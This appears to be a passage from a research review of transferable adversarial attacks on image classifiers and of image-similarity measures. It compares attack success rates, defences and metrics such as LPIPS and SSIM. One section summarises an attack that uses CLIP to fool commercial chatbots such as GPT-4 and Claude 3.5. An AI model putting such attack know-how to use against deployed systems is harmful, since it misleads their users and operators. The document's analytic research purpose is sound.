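1. Train all 512 on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, which takes 15 minutes each.
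2. Rank them by how well they fool DenseNet-121, and keep the best 40.
3. Train those 40 on the whole training set.
4. Attack each victim with the 40 generators in ranked order. The one-attempt score uses only the first. The others count a success if any of the first ten or forty altered versions of a photograph works.

The table gives average fooling rates, which here count every changed label.

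| Victims | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 | NAT, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2 | 34.2 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

Only the one-attempt column is comparable with the older generators' results, since they also had one attempt each. In that column, NAT scores higher than the older generators in all three groups, but not on every victim. On the two plain ViTs it scores 18.0% and 18.1%, slightly below BIA's 19.2% and 18.8%. NAT fools the transformers less often with forty attempts than it fools the convolutional networks with one.

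*NAT* ranks the generators with DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 41 victims. As a check, it repeats the ranking with the surrogate itself, which lowers the forty-attempt averages by less than 2 points. The check doesn't cover single attempts, where a change of ranking could matter more because the result depends on which generator ranks first.

LTP looks far weaker here than in the benchmark, scoring 17.9% on Swin instead of 94.1% and 11.7% on a ViT instead of 53.5%. The smaller budget must explain part of the difference. The surrogate may explain much of the rest, since P2FA also did worst on transformers when it used VGG-16. The two tests also differ in their photographs and possibly in the victims' exact weights. Any figure quoted for LTP on Swin should therefore come with the surrogate and the budget.

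Fooling rates vary widely within the groups. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that *NAT* lists with the hybrids, changes its label on 70.9% of NAT's images in one attempt, and on 44.3% to 51.3% of images from the four older generators. The rate for NAT's images is 92.1% on MobileViT, a small hybrid with transformer parts, but only 49.8% on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. It is 30.5% on BEiT, a transformer that first learns by filling in hidden parts of images. BEiT's rate is higher than that of the plain ViTs, so this kind of self-supervised training doesn't seem to protect a classifier.

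*NAT* also attacks nine classifiers trained on other data to recognize bird species, cars and aircraft, all built on ResNet-type networks. With one attempt, it lowers their average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%, while LTP lowers it to 50.1%. These generators therefore remained effective despite the change in training data and task, as long as the victim was still convolutional.

### Why transformers are harder to fool

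The simplest explanation is that most surrogates are convolutional, and that perturbations work best on victims that process images in a similar way. The benchmark allows a rough test because it includes a group of iterative attacks that modify the surrogate's internal computations, some with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and some with ViT. The comparison here uses the four attacks with the highest overall averages for each surrogate and excludes their scores on the surrogate itself. The four ResNet-50 attacks do between 15 and 34 points better on convolutional victims than on transformers. The four ViT attacks range from 9 points better on convolutional victims to 5 points better on transformers.

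Most of the gap therefore disappears when the surrogate is a transformer. The comparison isn't controlled, because the attacks differ, but the same thing happens with a generator. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CDA trained against an ordinary transformer beat dSVA on Swin and PiT. Similarity between surrogate and victim can't fully explain this, because attacks made on a ViT should then do clearly better on other transformers than on convolutional networks, and they do about equally well on both. The convolutional victims in the benchmark may be easier to fool.

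Age and training could partly explain the gap between convolutional networks and transformers. Three of the four convolutional victims in the benchmark are designs from 2015 or earlier, while the transformers are all from 2020 or later, when training methods had changed. In the *NAT* results, DenseNet-121 changes its label on 91.0% of images in one attempt, compared with 60.6% for EfficientNet and 50.7% for RDNet, a 2024 redesign of DenseNet. All three are convolutional, so something other than attention must be making the newer ones more resistant. AlexNet is an exception to this pattern. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require training a convolutional network and a transformer with the same recipe and attacking both.

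#### Coarse and fine patterns

Shaar and colleagues offer an explanation based on frequency. In their view, attacks that compute pixel changes directly tend to produce fine, noise-like patterns which exploit quirks of one architecture, while coarser patterns affect features that convolutional networks and transformers share. Their attack, LTA, changes a compressed description of the photograph instead of its pixels:

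1. Encode the photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and can rebuild the image from it.
2. Decode the current code into an image, make four randomly resized and cropped versions, and compute how changes to the code would raise the surrogate's error on them.
3. Adjust the code accordingly, with a penalty for pixel changes beyond 16/255. Every tenth step, also smooth the accumulated change to the code.
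4. Repeat for 150 steps.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA averages 86.5% on four transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best of seven competing attacks. Its perturbations consist mostly of coarse, low-frequency patterns, but other evidence suggests that frequency is a weak explanation for this transfer.

The first problem is that some of LTA's lead may come from making larger changes. Its penalty discourages changes beyond the budget but doesn't forbid them, while the pixel-based attacks it is compared with normally enforce the limit exactly. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, on a logarithmic scale where lower values mean larger changes. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of nearly 20 per pixel value. If no value had moved by more than 16, the ratio could not have been below 24.05, so LTA must exceed the nominal budget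 on at least some images.

The paper's own ablation doesn't support the explanation that coarser perturbations transfer better, either. Smoothing should make a perturbation coarser and so improve transfer, but adding it to the basic version of LTA lowered the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. This result doesn't refute the explanation, because smoothing also made the changes smaller, which by itself would lower the rate.

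The benchmark allows a cleaner comparison between MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that carries some momentum from one step to the next, and TIM, the same attack with the gradient smoothed at each step. At the same budget, smoothing lowers the average score on the four transformers from 22.8% to 18.5%. The score rises by less than a point on ViT and falls on the other three. Coarser patterns may still help a perturbation transfer, but they aren't enough on their own.

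#### One texture repeated on every image

*NAT* begins by observing that LTP and BIA put almost the same circular texture on every photograph. When LTP attacks the middle layer of VGG-16, 424 of the 512 neurons hardly change. The eight that change most all respond to similar circular patterns. The attack should therefore do badly against a classifier that relies little on such patterns.

NAT's gains over LTP fit this account, as does the success of ten different generators where one fails. However, any attack would do somewhat better with several attempts, and *NAT* doesn't compare its ten generators with ten versions of LTP. The account also explains little about ViTs, where replacing the circular texture with NAT's first choice did not improve on BIA.

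#### Features taken from transformers

According to Wang and colleagues, attacks on transformers work better when the generator learns from features that reflect the image's overall content, and dSVA is their example. dSVA has the highest ViT score of the seven attacks in its category, 56.3%, but LTP is less than 3 points behind, a gap that could be chance with 1,000 images. LTP beats dSVA by more than 30 points on each of PiT, Visformer and Swin. dSVA's generator learns from the features of DINO and MAE, which are usually plain ViTs, so its relative strength on ViT could come from the shared architecture rather than the kind of feature.

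The mismatch between surrogate and victim is the best supported of these explanations. So when a generator trained against a convolutional network rarely fools transformers, that doesn't show that transformers are safe from generators.

### Defended classifiers and the 40% floor

The first of the five defences is adversarial training. HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove the perturbation before classification. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and combines the predictions. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well.

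| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 42.1 | 94.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| LTP | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| dSVA | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| DiffAttack | 45.7 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 59.2 | 34.3 |
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

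LTP's 41.1% in the first column may be almost no evidence that the attack transfers, because the classifier probably gets about 40% of the photographs wrong without any attack. Attacks of very different strength all score near that level. I-FGSM, which barely transfers to anything, scores 39.7% on the same classifier, and the lowest score for any generator is 38.4%, from an attack called ADA. Wang and colleagues do not report the error on unaltered images, so the 40% is an estimate.

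Suppose the clean error is 38.4%. The formula for the minimum initially-correct rate then gives

$$\frac{41.1 - 38.4}{100 - 38.4} \approx 4.4\%$$

for LTP. Of the photographs that the classifier originally got right, LTP would have changed the answer on at least about one in 23. If the clean error is 39.7%, the figure falls to 2.3%. For OPS, the first assumption gives 36.5%, so this classifier isn't immune to transfer attacks in general. It mostly resists these generators. One pass over the 1,000 unaltered photographs would have settled the matter.

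Randomized smoothing also seems to have a floor near 26%, and the generators score 3 to 10 points above it. I-FGSM fools HGD only 5.9% of the time, but LTP fools it 97.3% of the time, about the same rate as for an undefended Inception-v3. A denoiser that removes one attack's perturbations can leave another's untouched, and a defence tested only on weak attacks will look much better than it is.

The ranking of the generators also changes. LTP beats GE-AdvGAN on every undefended victim, but on DiffPure GE-AdvGAN scores 45.3% and LTP only 26.0%. Coarse patterns may matter more here than on transformers, because adding noise and then removing it destroys fine detail first. Smoothing the gradient with TIM raised MI-FGSM's score on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, which supports this explanation. The strangest result is on NRP, where dSVA scores 15.3%, far below even I-FGSM. The choice of which purifier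 to report could make the same generator look strong or weak.

### Targeted attacks mostly fail against defences

M3D is the best of the three targeted generators in the benchmark. It makes VGG-16 choose the target class on 89.2% of images, Inception-v3 on 59.0%, Swin on 60.5% and ViT on 32.5%. TTP reaches 8.0% on ViT. L2T, the best iterative attack, learns which image transformations are most useful as it runs. It reaches 41.5% on ViT and 75.3% on PiT, compared with M3D's 35.8% on PiT.

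HGD fails again, with M3D scoring 80.2%. On the other four defences M3D scores 0.2%, 0.4%, 3.5% and 1.7%. The 0.2%, on the adversarially trained classifier, is two photographs. These targeted scores are easier to interpret than the untargeted ones because even a classifier that is often wrong will rarely choose the attacker's target class by mistake, so errors on clean images add little to the score.

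The targeted results for OPS need caution. OPS appears to reach the target 45.2% of the time on the adversarially trained classifier but only 19.7% of the time on undefended VGG-16. Every other targeted attack scores 0.3% or less on the adversarially trained classifier. The OPS numbers for the defences look like untargeted error rates entered by mistake, although nothing in the benchmark confirms this.

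### Generators beside iterative and latent-space attacks

Over all thirteen victims, LTP averages 75.1%, CDA 69.6%, dSVA 58.5% and GE-AdvGAN 52.2%. LTP is nearly level with MEF, which averages 77.5% and leads the iterative attacks that change only how the gradient is computed. DRA, which retrains the surrogate first, reaches 86.4%, and OPS reaches 91.2%. GE-AdvGAN is close to mid-ranking iterative attacks. These comparisons are rough because Wang and colleagues don't name the generators' surrogates, and they also don't account for computation. LTP needs a single pass per image, so an attacker might sensibly prefer it for altering a million images, but would have no reason to prefer it for just one.

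Latent-space attacks, which change an image through a generative model's internal code, vary in how well they transfer. DiffAttack gives up some transfer for better appearance, and does better with human raters than stronger attacks do. LTA transfers much better, scoring 71.3% on ViT and 63.9% on DiffPure with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. OPS scores 90.6% and 88.9% in the benchmark, but Shaar and colleagues did not compare it with LTA. The two studies use different photographs, but their figures for shared attacks are close enough for a rough comparison. LTA does best with VGG-16 as the surrogate, scoring 93.7% on ViT. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has simple, generic features that other classifiers share. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, since switching from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 lowered the ViT score of BFA, a strong feature-based attack, from 49.5% to 30.4%.

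Other attacks of this kind set no limit on pixel changes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a text description and steer a diffusion model towards an image that classifiers get wrong. At each stage of denoising, the method quickly predicts the finished image and computes the attack from that prediction. There is no original photograph to measure changes against, so the transfer rate can't be compared with rates measured under a 16/255 pixel limit.

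Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, go further by adding a second object, the carrier, to the background. They find that targeted transfer improves as the carrier comes to resemble the target class, and in one version it simply is an object of that class. They also prove a lower bound on the chance $T$ that a classifier picks the target:

$$T \ge 1 - \frac{2\bar{\kappa}}{\gamma^2}.$$

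Here $\bar{\kappa}$ limits how far real classifiers differ, on average, from an imaginary perfect one, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the perfect classifier scores the target above any other class. The bound requires $\gamma$ to be positive, so the perfect classifier would also output the target. The target label is therefore arguably correct in every case the theorem covers. For example, if a picture shows a dog in front of a fire truck, a classifier that outputs "fire truck" has labeled the less important object but hasn't confused the dog with a truck.

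### CLIP and multimodal models

Neither the benchmark nor *NAT* tests a generator on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, or on chatbots that accept images. The nearest evidence comes from UnivIntruder, an attack that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. It uses CLIP as its only surrogate to compute a single perturbation for one target class, then adds that perturbation to every image, without using a generator.

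CLIP turns both images and words into lists of numbers that it can compare. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be its image and text encoders, $x$ a clean image of class $y$, $t$ the target class and $\delta$ the perturbation. The attack chooses $\delta$ to raise

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E_I(x+\delta) - E_I(x),\; E_T(t) - E_T(y)\big)$$

relative to the same quantity for all the other classes. The perturbation should move the image in the direction that leads from, say, the word "cat" to the word "truck". Random rotations, shifts and changes of scale keep $\delta$ from depending on exact positions.

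The attacker needs the victim's list of class names but none of its training data, so this test is more demanding than one between two ImageNet classifiers. Xu and colleagues tested 85 classifiers and report targeted success rates of up to 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. They also report rates of up to 84% on image search engines such as Google and Baidu, and up to 80% on the chatbots GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. These are the best results for each type of victim, so typical rates must be lower, and newer models have replaced both chatbots. The results are still good evidence that perturbations can transfer from one public model to commercial systems with different designs and training data. It is an open question whether a GAN-style generator could do the same, and training one against CLIP would be a natural way to find out.

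## Measuring how far an image has moved from its original

The automatic tests of imperceptibility are full-reference measures, which compare each altered image with its original. Some add up pixel changes, while others run both images through a neural network.

For example, a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored in three equal colour channels, might have pixel values with a mean of 128 and a variance of 400. Adding 16 to every value makes the whole photograph slightly brighter, while raising or lowering each pixel's value by 16 at random covers it with grain. Both changes use the whole of a 16/255 budget, but most people would find the grain far more noticeable.

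### Norms, mean squared error and PSNR

Let $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ be the change to pixel value $i$, and $n$ the number of pixel values. The three common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of nonzero } \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

All three norms are zero for identical images and grow as the image changes, up to $n$ for L0, $255\sqrt{n}$ for L2 and 255 for L-infinity. The L0 norm counts a change of 1 the same as a change of 200. The L-infinity norm, which the perturbation budget limits, measures only the largest change. The L2 norm includes every change but grows with the size of the image. The L2 norm of the brightening is 6,208 on this photograph but would be 887 on a 32-by-32 colour image, so an L2 figure means little without the image size and pixel scale.

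Mean squared error (MSE) removes the dependence on size, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

PSNR is infinite for identical images and 0 when one image is all black and the other all white. A higher PSNR means the image has changed less, and a gain of 6 decibels means the typical change has halved. Both alterations in the example have an MSE of 256 and a PSNR of 24.05 decibels.

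The PSNR of a bounded attack is lowest when every pixel value changes by the full budget, so PSNR mainly measures how much of the budget the attack used. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.61 decibels for PGD and 26.18 for OPS at a budget of 16, which correspond to typical (root-mean-square) changes of about 9.5 and 12.5.

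None of these measures depends on where the changes are or how they relate to their neighbours, so they can't distinguish brightening from grain. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) also point out that blur changes the look of an image a great deal but the L2 norm only a little.

Averages can also mislead. In *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the SmoothFool attack looks worse than FGSM by average MSE (65.26 against 59.20) but better by average PSNR (34.40 against 30.42). This can happen if SmoothFool changes most images slightly and a few heavily, because those few dominate the average MSE, while the logarithm in PSNR reduces their influence. A paper should therefore report the spread across images along with the average.

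### SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, usually after conversion to greyscale, and averages the results. For one window,

$$\text{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1}}_{l} \times \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2}}_{cs},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two windows, which is high when they are light and dark in the same places. The constants, normally $C_1 = 6.5$ and $C_2 = 58.5$, prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, give the range as -1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. Negative scores occur when light and dark are reversed.

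Suppose every window of the example photograph has the mean and variance of the whole. Brightening changes only the mean, from 128 to 144, so the second factor stays at 1:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2 \times 128 \times 144 + 6.5}{128^2 + 144^2 + 6.5} \approx 0.993.$$

Random grain leaves the mean alone but adds its own variance of 256 to the altered window. The covariance stays at 400, because the grain is unrelated to the picture:

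$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2 \times 400 + 58.5}{400 + 656 + 58.5} \approx 0.77.$$

On a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, the original variance and the covariance are both zero, so the same grain scores 58.5/314.5, or about 0.19. On a busy patch with a variance of 2,500, it scores 0.95. This matches ordinary experience, since grain is easier to see in sky than in gravel. Because SSIM depends on the patch in this way, two attacks with the same budget can get different scores just because one paper chose photographs with more sky.

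The brightness factor depends on relative change. If a dark patch's mean rises from 10 to 26, the factor falls to 0.67, but the same 16-level rise at mid-grey lowers it by less than 0.01.

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats the comparison on the full image and on four successively halved versions:

$$\text{MS-SSIM} = l_5^{\,0.1333} \prod_{j=1}^{5} cs_j^{\,\beta_j}, \qquad \beta = (0.0448,\; 0.2856,\; 0.3001,\; 0.2363,\; 0.1333).$$

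MS-SSIM compares brightness only at the coarsest scale and gives the finest scale the smallest exponent. Halving an image's width and height averages neighbouring pixels, so independent grain loses three quarters of its variance each time. If the photograph consists of large shapes and keeps its variance of 400 at every scale, the grain scores about 0.96. MS-SSIM therefore penalises fine noise only lightly, and many bounded attacks produce such noise. For FGSM at a budget of 8, Liu and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.928 and an MS-SSIM of 0.992. Standard MS-SSIM also doesn't suit tiny images, because a 32-pixel image would be only 2 pixels wide at the fifth scale.

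### CIEDE2000 measures colour difference

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. It first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into lightness, chroma (how strong the colour is) and hue. With $\Delta L'$, $\Delta C'$ and $\Delta H'$ for the differences in these three,

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T \frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

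The divisors $S$ shrink differences in regions of colour space where people are less sensitive to them, and $R_T$ corrects a problem with blues. Identical colours score 0, and black against white scores 100. A common rule of thumb is that people begin to notice a difference of 1 or 2 between two large flat patches placed side by side.

The measure compares pixels one at a time and ignores their neighbours, so it barely distinguishes grain from brightening. Raising a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 144 gives a difference of about 5.7, lowering it to 112 gives about 6.3, and grain is a mixture of the two.

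It does detect changes in colour. If the grain changed each channel separately, so that one pixel gained 16 in red and blue and lost 16 in green, the difference would be about 18, roughly three times as large as before, while the norms and PSNR would stay the same.

The next table adds the example of the wall that an attacker repaints from cream to pale green. The wall fills half of a photograph of the same size, and its colour changes from (245, 235, 200) to (195, 235, 200), a drop of 50 in red alone. The SSIM figures exclude the edges of the wall.

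| Measure | Identical images | Better | Brightening | Grain | Green wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, as a share of values | 0% | lower | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| L2 | 0 | lower | 6,208 | 6,208 | 7,920 |
| L-infinity | 0 | lower | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| MSE | 0 | lower | 256 | 256 | 417 |
| PSNR | infinite | higher | 24.05 | 24.05 | 21.9 |
| SSIM | 1 | higher | 0.993 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| MS-SSIM | 1 | higher | 0.999 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
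| CIEDE2000, average | 0 | lower | 5.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

The green wall has the worst PSNR of the three alterations but the best SSIM. SSIM registers almost no change because the wall keeps its texture and becomes only slightly darker in greyscale. The average colour difference also understates the change. The difference is about 15 on the wall and 0 everywhere else, so the average is 7.7, which is not far above the figure for grey grain.

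### LPIPS, step by step

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, although it is a distance: 0 for identical images, and higher for worse matches. It has no natural upper limit. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind BIA) built it on the finding that the features inside an image classifier track human judgements of similarity better than pixel values do. The computation has four steps:

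1. **Features.** Run both images through the same pretrained network, called the backbone, which is usually AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. Keep the outputs of several layers (five in AlexNet). Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. **Normalization.** Divide each list by its length, so that its squares add up to one.
3. **Learned weights.** Subtract the two lists at each position, and multiply each difference by a weight that belongs to that feature.
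4. **Averaging.** Square the results and add them up at each position, average over all positions in the layer, and add the layers together.

As a formula, with $u$ and $u'$ for the normalized lists, $p$ for a position, $N_\ell$ for the number of positions in layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ for the weights,

$$d(x, x') = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{N_\ell} \sum_p \big\| w_\ell \odot (u_{\ell p} - u'_{\ell p}) \big\|_2^2.$$

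Suppose a layer has two features, and at one position they go from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After normalization they go from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a difference of 0.2 in each. With both weights at 1, that position contributes 0.08. With weights of 0.5 and 0, it contributes 0.01. If the features had gone from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the contribution would be zero, because normalization removes overall strength.

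The weights are fitted to human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64×64-pixel patch and two distorted versions, and asked which was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical faults of image-processing networks. In the standard version of LPIPS, the backbone stays fixed and only these weights are fitted, 1,152 of them for AlexNet. A small extra network takes the two distances $d_0$ and $d_1$ and predicts which version the person chose. Training adjusts this network and the weights together to reduce the cross-entropy of the predictions, and keeps every weight at zero or above. About half of the weights for AlexNet end up at exactly zero, so a change that affects only the corresponding features doesn't alter the LPIPS distance. The share of zero weights is highest in the first layer, at about 80%, and falls to 28% in the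 last.

On patches not used in training, LPIPS with AlexNet matched 69.8% of people's choices, compared with 63.2% for the L2 norm and 63.1% for SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

LPIPS can't be calculated by hand for the brightening and the grain, because it depends on the photograph and the backbone. It would normally be higher for the grain, which adds fine edges everywhere, than for the brightening, which leaves edges and textures in place.

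### Why LPIPS scores don't carry over between papers

The fitting doesn't set the scale of the distances, because if every distance doubled, the small extra network could adjust and predict the same choices as before. The data determine only which of two distortions is closer to the original. AlexNet and VGG have different features and separately fitted weights, so a distance of 0.2 doesn't mean the same amount of visible change with both. Similarly, a 10% change in one measure's score isn't equivalent to a 10% change in another's, so *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) counts how often an attack reverses a measure's choice between two images.

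A newer backbone isn't necessarily better either. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also agreed better with people, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which the relationship could be negative.

Image size affects the score because each filter covers a fixed number of pixels. Shrinking a photograph before scoring it blurs away fine noise, and enlarging it turns single-pixel specks into blotches. The weights were fitted on 64-pixel patches, so *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) cuts each image into patches of that size and averages their scores. Most attack papers score the whole image at once. The pixel scale can also cause errors, because the released code is written for values from -1 to 1 by default.

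Published scores suggest how large these effects can be. Liu and colleagues report an average LPIPS of 0.011 for FGSM, at 30.42 decibels. Dai and colleagues report 0.155 for PGD, at 28.61 decibels. The second mean squared error is about 1.5 times the first, but the second LPIPS score is 14 times the first. The attacks and photographs differ, but the set-up probably explains much of the gap, because five of the six image collections in *Hide and Seek* contain small images, while Dai and colleagues used ImageNet-style photographs.

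This also rules out a universal threshold for "invisible". In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) take from earlier work the rule that people can see a change when LPIPS is above 0.5. They then show that an attack can push nearly every image in a validation set past 0.5 while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 of the range, or about 13/255. They consider such changes nearly imperceptible, which is open to doubt because a pattern with changes of 13 can be quite visible on smooth surfaces. But the rule can also miss visible changes. OPS scores only 0.293 in the tests by Dai and colleagues, who describe its images as having visible artifacts.

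When an image has barely changed, small differences in LPIPS can be meaningless. *T-MLA* (2025), which attacks image-compression networks, finds that PSNR and LPIPS no longer agree closely once PSNR exceeds 50 decibels. At that point, pixels typically change by less than one intensity level, so it matters little to most people which of two such images has the lower score.

### DISTS and TOPIQ

DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) applies the idea of SSIM to the features of a VGG network. For each feature map it computes two numbers with the same form as SSIM's two factors, but over the whole map instead of a small window. The first, $l$, compares the means of the two maps, which describe texture. The second, $s$, compares how the features vary across the image, which describes structure. Then

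$$\text{DISTS} = 1 - \sum_{i,j} \big( \alpha_{ij}\, l_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\, s_{ij} \big),$$

where $i$ runs over layers (including the raw pixels), $j$ over the feature maps in a layer, and the learned weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to one. Identical images score 0, and scores approach 1 as the images lose all resemblance.

DISTS tolerates replacing one patch of grass with another because a mean over the whole map contains no positions. This is sensible for judging compression, but it is a weakness for measuring attacks, since anyone comparing the two images closely could see that the blades had moved.

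TOPIQ has no compact formula because a trained network computes the score directly from the images. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) describes it as the previous state of the art. TOPIQ works from the top down, using features that represent whole objects to direct attention to the places in the finer features where damage matters most. Higher scores are better, the reverse of LPIPS and DISTS. As with LPIPS, the scale comes from the training data. The version that compares an image with its original is called TOPIQ-FR and is easy to confuse with a no-reference version.

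The measures often give conflicting results for real attacks. These are average scores from Dai and colleagues for four attacks at a budget of 16. MDCSMI is a version of MI-FGSM that adapts the step size for each pixel value.

| Attack | PSNR | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS | TOPIQ-FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.61 | 0.953 | 0.155 | 0.172 | 0.741 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.92 | 0.923 | 0.289 | 0.215 | 0.606 |
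| MDCSMI | 25.57 | 0.903 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.547 |
| OPS | 26.18 | 0.879 | 0.293 | 0.276 | 0.440 |

PGD images are closest to the originals on every measure. MDCSMI images are furthest by PSNR and LPIPS, and OPS images are furthest by the other three measures. OPS and MI-FGSM have nearly the same LPIPS scores, but their TOPIQ-FR scores are far apart, so an author could present OPS as no more visible than MI-FGSM by reporting LPIPS alone.

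### Attacks on LPIPS, and the variants meant to resist them

LPIPS measures the distance between two images using a classifier's features, so the methods that fool classifiers work on it too. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) used 30 photographs to show that it can be made to rate similar-looking images as far apart and different-looking images as close.

Their first attack searches for an image that looks different from the original but has a low LPIPS distance from it. They measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the photograph's pixels towards an unrelated image as far as possible without exceeding that distance. With the VGG backbone, the L2 distance from the original to the result was about 16 times that to the noisy copy. The result looked completely different, but its LPIPS distance was no larger than the noisy copy's.

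The second attack raised the LPIPS distance between a photograph and an altered copy as far as it could while keeping the L2 change small. The distance from the original to its near-copy reached 3.12 times the average distance between two different photographs in the collection for VGG, and 1.74 times for SqueezeNet.

Ghildyal and Liu tested more measures on 12,227 cases in which five people had all chosen the same image as closer to the original. They altered that image slightly and checked whether the measure now ranked the other one as closer. Among cases where the measure had initially matched people's choice, PGD limited to changes of about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale flipped the ranking 78% of the time for LPIPS with AlexNet, 88% for LPIPS with VGG, 54% for SSIM, 24% for the L2 norm and 21% for DISTS. DISTS was much less robust to changing one pixel of a 64-pixel patch, which flipped its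 ranking in 67% of cases, compared with 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet.

They also tried stAdv, which bends the image by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values. They used it to attack LPIPS with AlexNet, kept 2,726 successful attacks whose images looked unchanged to them, and tested those images on other measures. The images flipped 4% of SSIM's rankings and 6% of DISTS's. When they added 20 steps of PGD, the rates rose to 26% and 33%. Attacks on one measure can therefore transfer to others, much as attacks on classifiers do.

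Researchers have proposed several more robust measures:

- **E-LPIPS** applies the same random transformation to both images, such as a shift, a flip or a swap of colour channels, and averages LPIPS over many such draws. It also includes the raw pixels and every convolutional layer. The first attack above then moved the image 3 times as far as the noisy copy instead of 16, and the second reached 0.63 of the average distance between photographs. Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 draws for a precise score, so it costs hundreds of times as much as plain LPIPS.
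- **ST-LPIPS** changes the backbone's architecture so that a shift of one pixel hardly affects the score. Under the combined attack by Ghildyal and Liu, 13% of its choices flipped with AlexNet, even though the attack had targeted that same backbone. For LPIPS with VGG the figure was 43%.
- **R-LPIPS** uses adversarial training, so the measure learns from patches that already carry an attack on it. On one group of distortions, agreement with human choices under attack fell from 83.0% to 74.8%, compared with a fall from 83.5% to 68.4% for LPIPS. That is a partial improvement.
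- **LipSim** has a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, first show that DreamSim, a newer measure based on three vision transformers, is also easy to fool. They then train a network to imitate it under the constraint that its score can never change by more than the L2 norm of the perturbation.
- **BiRQA** replaces most of the deep backbone with simple maps of structure, colour difference and texture. It trains on attacked images mixed with clean ones whose ranking must stay correct. Under attack, the rank correlation with human scores (1 for the same order) rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84.

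The R-LPIPS paper shows that images with LPIPS above 0.5 get very low R-LPIPS scores, and treats this as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence because R-LPIPS has its own fitted weights, so 0.5 on its scale may be a much larger change than 0.5 on the LPIPS scale. The agreement between R-LPIPS and human choices is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

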